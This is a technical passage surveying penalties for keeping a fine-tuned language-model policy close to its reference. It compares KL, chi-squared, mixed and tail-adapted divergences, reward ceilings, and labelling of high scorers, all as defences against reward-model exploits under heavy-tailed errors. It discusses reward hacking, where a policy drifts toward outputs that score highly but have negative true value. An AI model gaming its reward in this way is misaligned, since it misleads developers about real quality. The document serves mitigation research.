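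In *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) studied the worst-case probability of exceeding a high level, starting from a power-law reference model. Under the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale of losses, the exponent of the worst-case tail depends only on how the analyst measures distance, not on the reference model's exponent. With divergences based on density ratios, the reference model's tail matters more. In either case the analyst's choice of measure largely determines the answer, and they describe the tail exponent that could guide this choice as notoriously difficult to estimate.

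### Penalties fitted to the tail

Kruse and colleagues' remedy was to design divergences that lie between the two. As before, what matters about a divergence E₀[F(w)] is how fast F grows. They choose F so that an alternative to a given reference model has a finite divergence, roughly speaking, when its losses have a finite moment of order k, for some k above 1 that the analyst picks. For a lognormal model whose logarithm has variance ½, this gives, up to constants,

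F(w) = w exp(k √(log w))

for large w. For small w they use w log w, as in KL. At a density ratio of one million, F(w)/w is about 14 for KL, about 1,700 for the new divergence with k = 2, and about a million for chi-squared. The optimal weights grow faster than any power of the score but more slowly than an exponential.

Kruse and colleagues tried this on a model of solar particle events, which matter for the safety of spacecraft crews. They first set the limit on the polynomial divergence so that the worst-case average was 10% above the model's average, then calculated the worst case under a comparable limit on the new divergence. With the chi-squared order, the margin rose to only 10.1% to 10.3%, depending on k. With a polynomial of order 1.1, it rose to between 11% and 44%. Switching divergence can therefore have a very small or a large effect, depending on settings that they admit are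 hard to choose.

Zhang and colleagues, in their work on heavy-tailed rewards, arrived at a similar function:

F(w) = w (log(w + A))^(1/θ)

Here θ is the exponent in an error tail that falls like exp(−(x/K)^θ), and A is a constant of at least 1. The penalty grows like w log w, as KL does, when θ = 1, and like w(log w)² when θ = ½. For this tail, the intermediate divergence of Kruse and colleagues is proportional to w(log w)^(k/θ), so when k = 1 it grows at the same rate as the penalty for large w.

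The difference between k = 1 and k above 1 matters when the function is used as a penalty. With k = 1 and coefficient b, the optimal weights grow like exp((U/b)^θ), while the tail falls like exp(−(U/K)^θ). If b is below K, the weights grow faster than the tail falls and the objective has no maximum, just as a KL penalty fails for an exponential true value when b is too small. The penalty is therefore only just strong enough for its tail, and a developer who sets b below K after underestimating K gets no protection. With k above 1, the weights grow more slowly than the tail falls for every b, so the penalty tolerates mistakes about K, though not large mistakes about θ.

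Zhang and colleagues use their function for proofs and train with Rényi penalties. They show that the average size of the error under a new policy is at most K times a multiple of the divergence plus 2, with K adjusted to their definition of the tail. This bound isn't zero even when the policy stays at the reference, because F(1) isn't zero, so it describes how errors grow in large moves but doesn't help with small ones. They leave choosing the Rényi order from data as an open problem. Samples of scores can't easily solve it because they contain so little information about rare outputs.

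### Exponential weights first, linear weights later

Another option doesn't need an estimate of θ. It combines the two penalties:

b₁ KL + (b₂/2) chi-squared

At the optimum, the score minus the rate at which the penalty grows must again be the same for every output, which gives

b₁ log w + b₂ w = U − c,

where c is the constant that makes the weights average to 1. A small increase in U raises w by w/(b₁ + b₂w) for each unit of score. Let r = b₁/b₂. When w is well below r, the KL term dominates and the weight grows exponentially, as exp(U/b₁). When w is well above r, the chi-squared term dominates and the weight rises along a straight line with slope 1/b₂. The exact solution is

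w = r W(exp((U − c)/b₁)/r),

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of x·exp(x). No output ever gets a weight of exactly zero.

Huang and colleagues use r = 1 and prove the same guarantees for any r between 0 and 1. They include the KL term because their method recovers a reward from each density ratio, and it can't do this for outputs whose probability a pure chi-squared penalty has cut to zero. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the same sum of penalties in a method that learns from both comparisons and numerical ratings.

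With r = 1, the mixed rule gains 0.573 in true reward at 0.17 nats if the proxy is harmless and 0.311 if there are exploits. That is 0.010 less than exponential tilting in the harmless case and 0.23 more with exploits. The mixed rule achieves about four fifths of the linear rule's improvement over exponential tilting when there are exploits, while giving up less than a quarter as much reward when the proxy is harmless.

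The low cost has a simple explanation. For Gaussian scores and small moves, the fraction of the gain that a rule loses depends on how much less its weights curve upward than exponential ones do. For the mixed rule, this fraction is approximately

KL / (2(1 + r)²),

while for the linear rule it is KL/2. Setting r = 1 therefore removes about three quarters of the loss, and r = 3 removes about 94% of it. For larger moves the saving shrinks, since more of the probability goes to outputs whose weights are far above r.

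Exponential tilting has the highest expected gain of the three rules if the probability of exploits is below about 4%, the mixed rule does between 4% and 38%, and the linear rule does above that. A developer with only a vague worry about exploits would choose the mixed rule. The linear rule is still the minimax regret choice, though narrowly, with a largest regret of 0.046 against 0.059 for the mixed rule.

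In Huang and colleagues' four-response example, the error comes from missing data. A safe response makes up half of the reference policy's outputs. Two others are rare, and a dataset of n comparisons has about a one-in-seven chance of including neither. If the reward model then rates the wrong one as good, a KL coefficient below 1/(2 log n) puts far too much probability on that response, and a larger coefficient keeps the policy too close to the reference. With 10,000 comparisons, that boundary is about 0.054. The mixed penalty can use a coefficient of around 1/√n, or 0.01, and its shortfall against the safe response is of that order.

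Wu and colleagues also report an advantage for a mixed penalty when training collects new comparisons as it goes. The constant in their bound is 1 for KL and below 1 for the mixture, and in simulations with ten possible responses the mixture came closer to its own optimum than KL did. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty. Their mixture adds the full chi-squared divergence to KL, so at the same coefficient it is three times as strong as KL near the reference policy. As before, they measure the shortfall in the penalized objective, not in true reward.

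### Setting the crossover

None of these papers gives a method for choosing r when the error tail is unknown. The following rule is an inference from the sample-size limit, and none of the papers tests it.

Suppose that people have checked n outputs from the reference policy against their true value and found no serious errors. With 95% confidence, serious errors then make up less than about 3/n of the reference policy's outputs. If no such output has a weight above w, they make up less than 3w/n of the new policy's outputs. A developer who will accept a share d of serious errors can therefore let weights grow exponentially up to

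r = dn/3

and linearly beyond that. With 3,000 clean checks and d = 1%, r is 10. With 300 clean checks, r is 1.

Under the mixed rule, weights keep rising above r, so r isn't a hard cap. In the example with 1% exploits, the rule with r = 1 still raises their share to 4.7% at 0.17 nats. A developer who wants a strict limit could cap the density ratio. Kruse and colleagues point out that the optimum under a cap of C gives zero weight to everything below a threshold and a weight of C to everything above it. This keeps the top 1/C of outputs and ignores differences in score within that group.

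The rule also shows when checking is worthwhile. A typical output of a policy at K nats has a density ratio of around exp(K), so the mixed rule behaves much like exponential tilting if r is far above exp(K) and much like the linear rule if r is far below it. At 4.16 nats, exp(K) is 64, and reaching r = 64 with d = 1% takes about 19,000 clean checks. A developer who trains that far with only a few hundred clean checks is in practice using the linear rule. The guarantee in the theorem by Huang and colleagues also doesn't cover values of r above 1.

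The checks have to compare each output's score with its true value. Scores alone, however many, would justify a high r only if high scores were never wrong.

### Putting a ceiling on the score

A developer can also change the reward and keep the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out the failure caused by heavy tails, and the simplest way to get one is to cap the scores. This works surprisingly well in the examples so far. With a cap of 2, exponential tilting at 0.17 nats gains 0.58 if the proxy is harmless and 0.46 if 1% of outputs are exploits. It beats the linear rule in both cases and gives up only about 0.005 relative to plain exponential tilting.

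At such a small divergence, the policy makes little use of the top 2% of honest outputs, so it loses almost nothing by treating them as equal. The exploits lose most of their advantage because they now score no higher than a good honest answer. If the penalty is so weak that the policy produces only outputs at the ceiling, 31% of them are exploits, but the true gain is still positive, at 0.16. At that divergence (3.4 nats), the linear rule would make the policy much worse than the reference.

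A ceiling on scores limits how much a developer can gain by optimizing harder. With accurate Gaussian scores and a ceiling of 2, the highest possible gain is 2.37, at 3.8 nats. At the same divergence, the linear rule gains 2.55 and the exponential rule 2.75, and both can gain more at higher divergence. The ceiling helps only if it is below the exploits' scores, and it doesn't protect against a bad output that scores just under it.

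A ceiling gives up the most true reward when the true value is heavy-tailed. In the example where one output in 10,000 scores 20, exponential tilting with a ceiling of 2 gains 0.58 whether or not the rare high scores are correct. If they are correct, that is 0.26 less than plain tilting gains. A ceiling would cause the same problem for Kwa and colleagues' stock-trading agent. They contrast that agent with Atari games, where researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1, and suggest that altering the reward does less harm when it was never exactly what the designers wanted.

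Bounding the average reward, instead of each output's score, makes matters worse when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function to the average. A higher average can improve this objective only by a limited amount, so the best policies reach a high average with almost no KL divergence, by producing extreme errors very rarely. Their true value is then about the same as the reference policy's.

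*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tests reward ceilings in training runs. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, and lowering the ceiling had a similar effect. Reward functions that rise quickly and then level off gradually towards the ceiling worked well, but one that started slowly and levelled off abruptly led to reward hacking later in training. A gradual curve is also less sensitive to the exact position of the ceiling, which is otherwise an arbitrary choice. Kruse and colleagues similarly object that analysts who truncate the reference model to deal with heavy tails choose the cutoff arbitrarily.

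### Labelling the highest scorers

These options all deal with not knowing what high-scoring outputs are like, and it is often easier to check some of those outputs. In the example with 1% exploits, a developer who starts with a 50% probability that exploits exist and checks random outputs from the reference policy needs 183 clean checks to bring that probability down to the 14% threshold. If the developer checks only outputs that score above 3, one clean check is enough. Exploits, if there are any, make up 88% of those outputs, so a clean check lowers the probability from 50% to about 11%. Finding one such output takes about 90 sampled responses if there are exploits and about 740 if there are none, but the reward model scores them automatically.

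The developer can also use the labels to estimate E[V | U] and tilt by that estimate instead of the raw score. In the exploit example, the developer would learn from the labels that a score of 5 means a true value of −5. Exponential tilting of the corrected scores then gains 0.62 at 0.17 nats, against 0.37 for the linear rule on the raw scores. The same procedure keeps the full weight of outputs that score 20 if they turn out to be real discoveries, while no fixed penalty can both correct for exploits and keep that weight.

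Labels are most useful for high-scoring responses because mistakes there have the largest effect. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang et al.) finds that a proxy that is inaccurate only among the best responses can look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but the win rate collapses as the divergence grows. These errors dominate the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence because exponential tilting multiplies their influence. A developer who tests a policy only at small divergences could easily miss the problem.

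The estimate is less reliable where labels are scarce. If the true values at a given score have a standard deviation of 1, 100 labels determine their average to within about 0.1. But outputs that score 20 are so rare that getting even ten to label takes about 100,000 responses to one prompt. The average can also combine very different outputs. If half of the outputs at some score are discoveries and half are exploits, the corrected score falls between their true values, and the developer needs features other than the score to tell them apart.

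Labels from one prompt help with another only if the reward model makes the same kind of mistake on both. That is plausible for a general bias, such as overrating long or flattering answers, but not for an error that depends on the details of one question. A developer can't label enough outputs for every prompt, so the penalty or the ceiling has to provide some protection against these prompt-specific errors.
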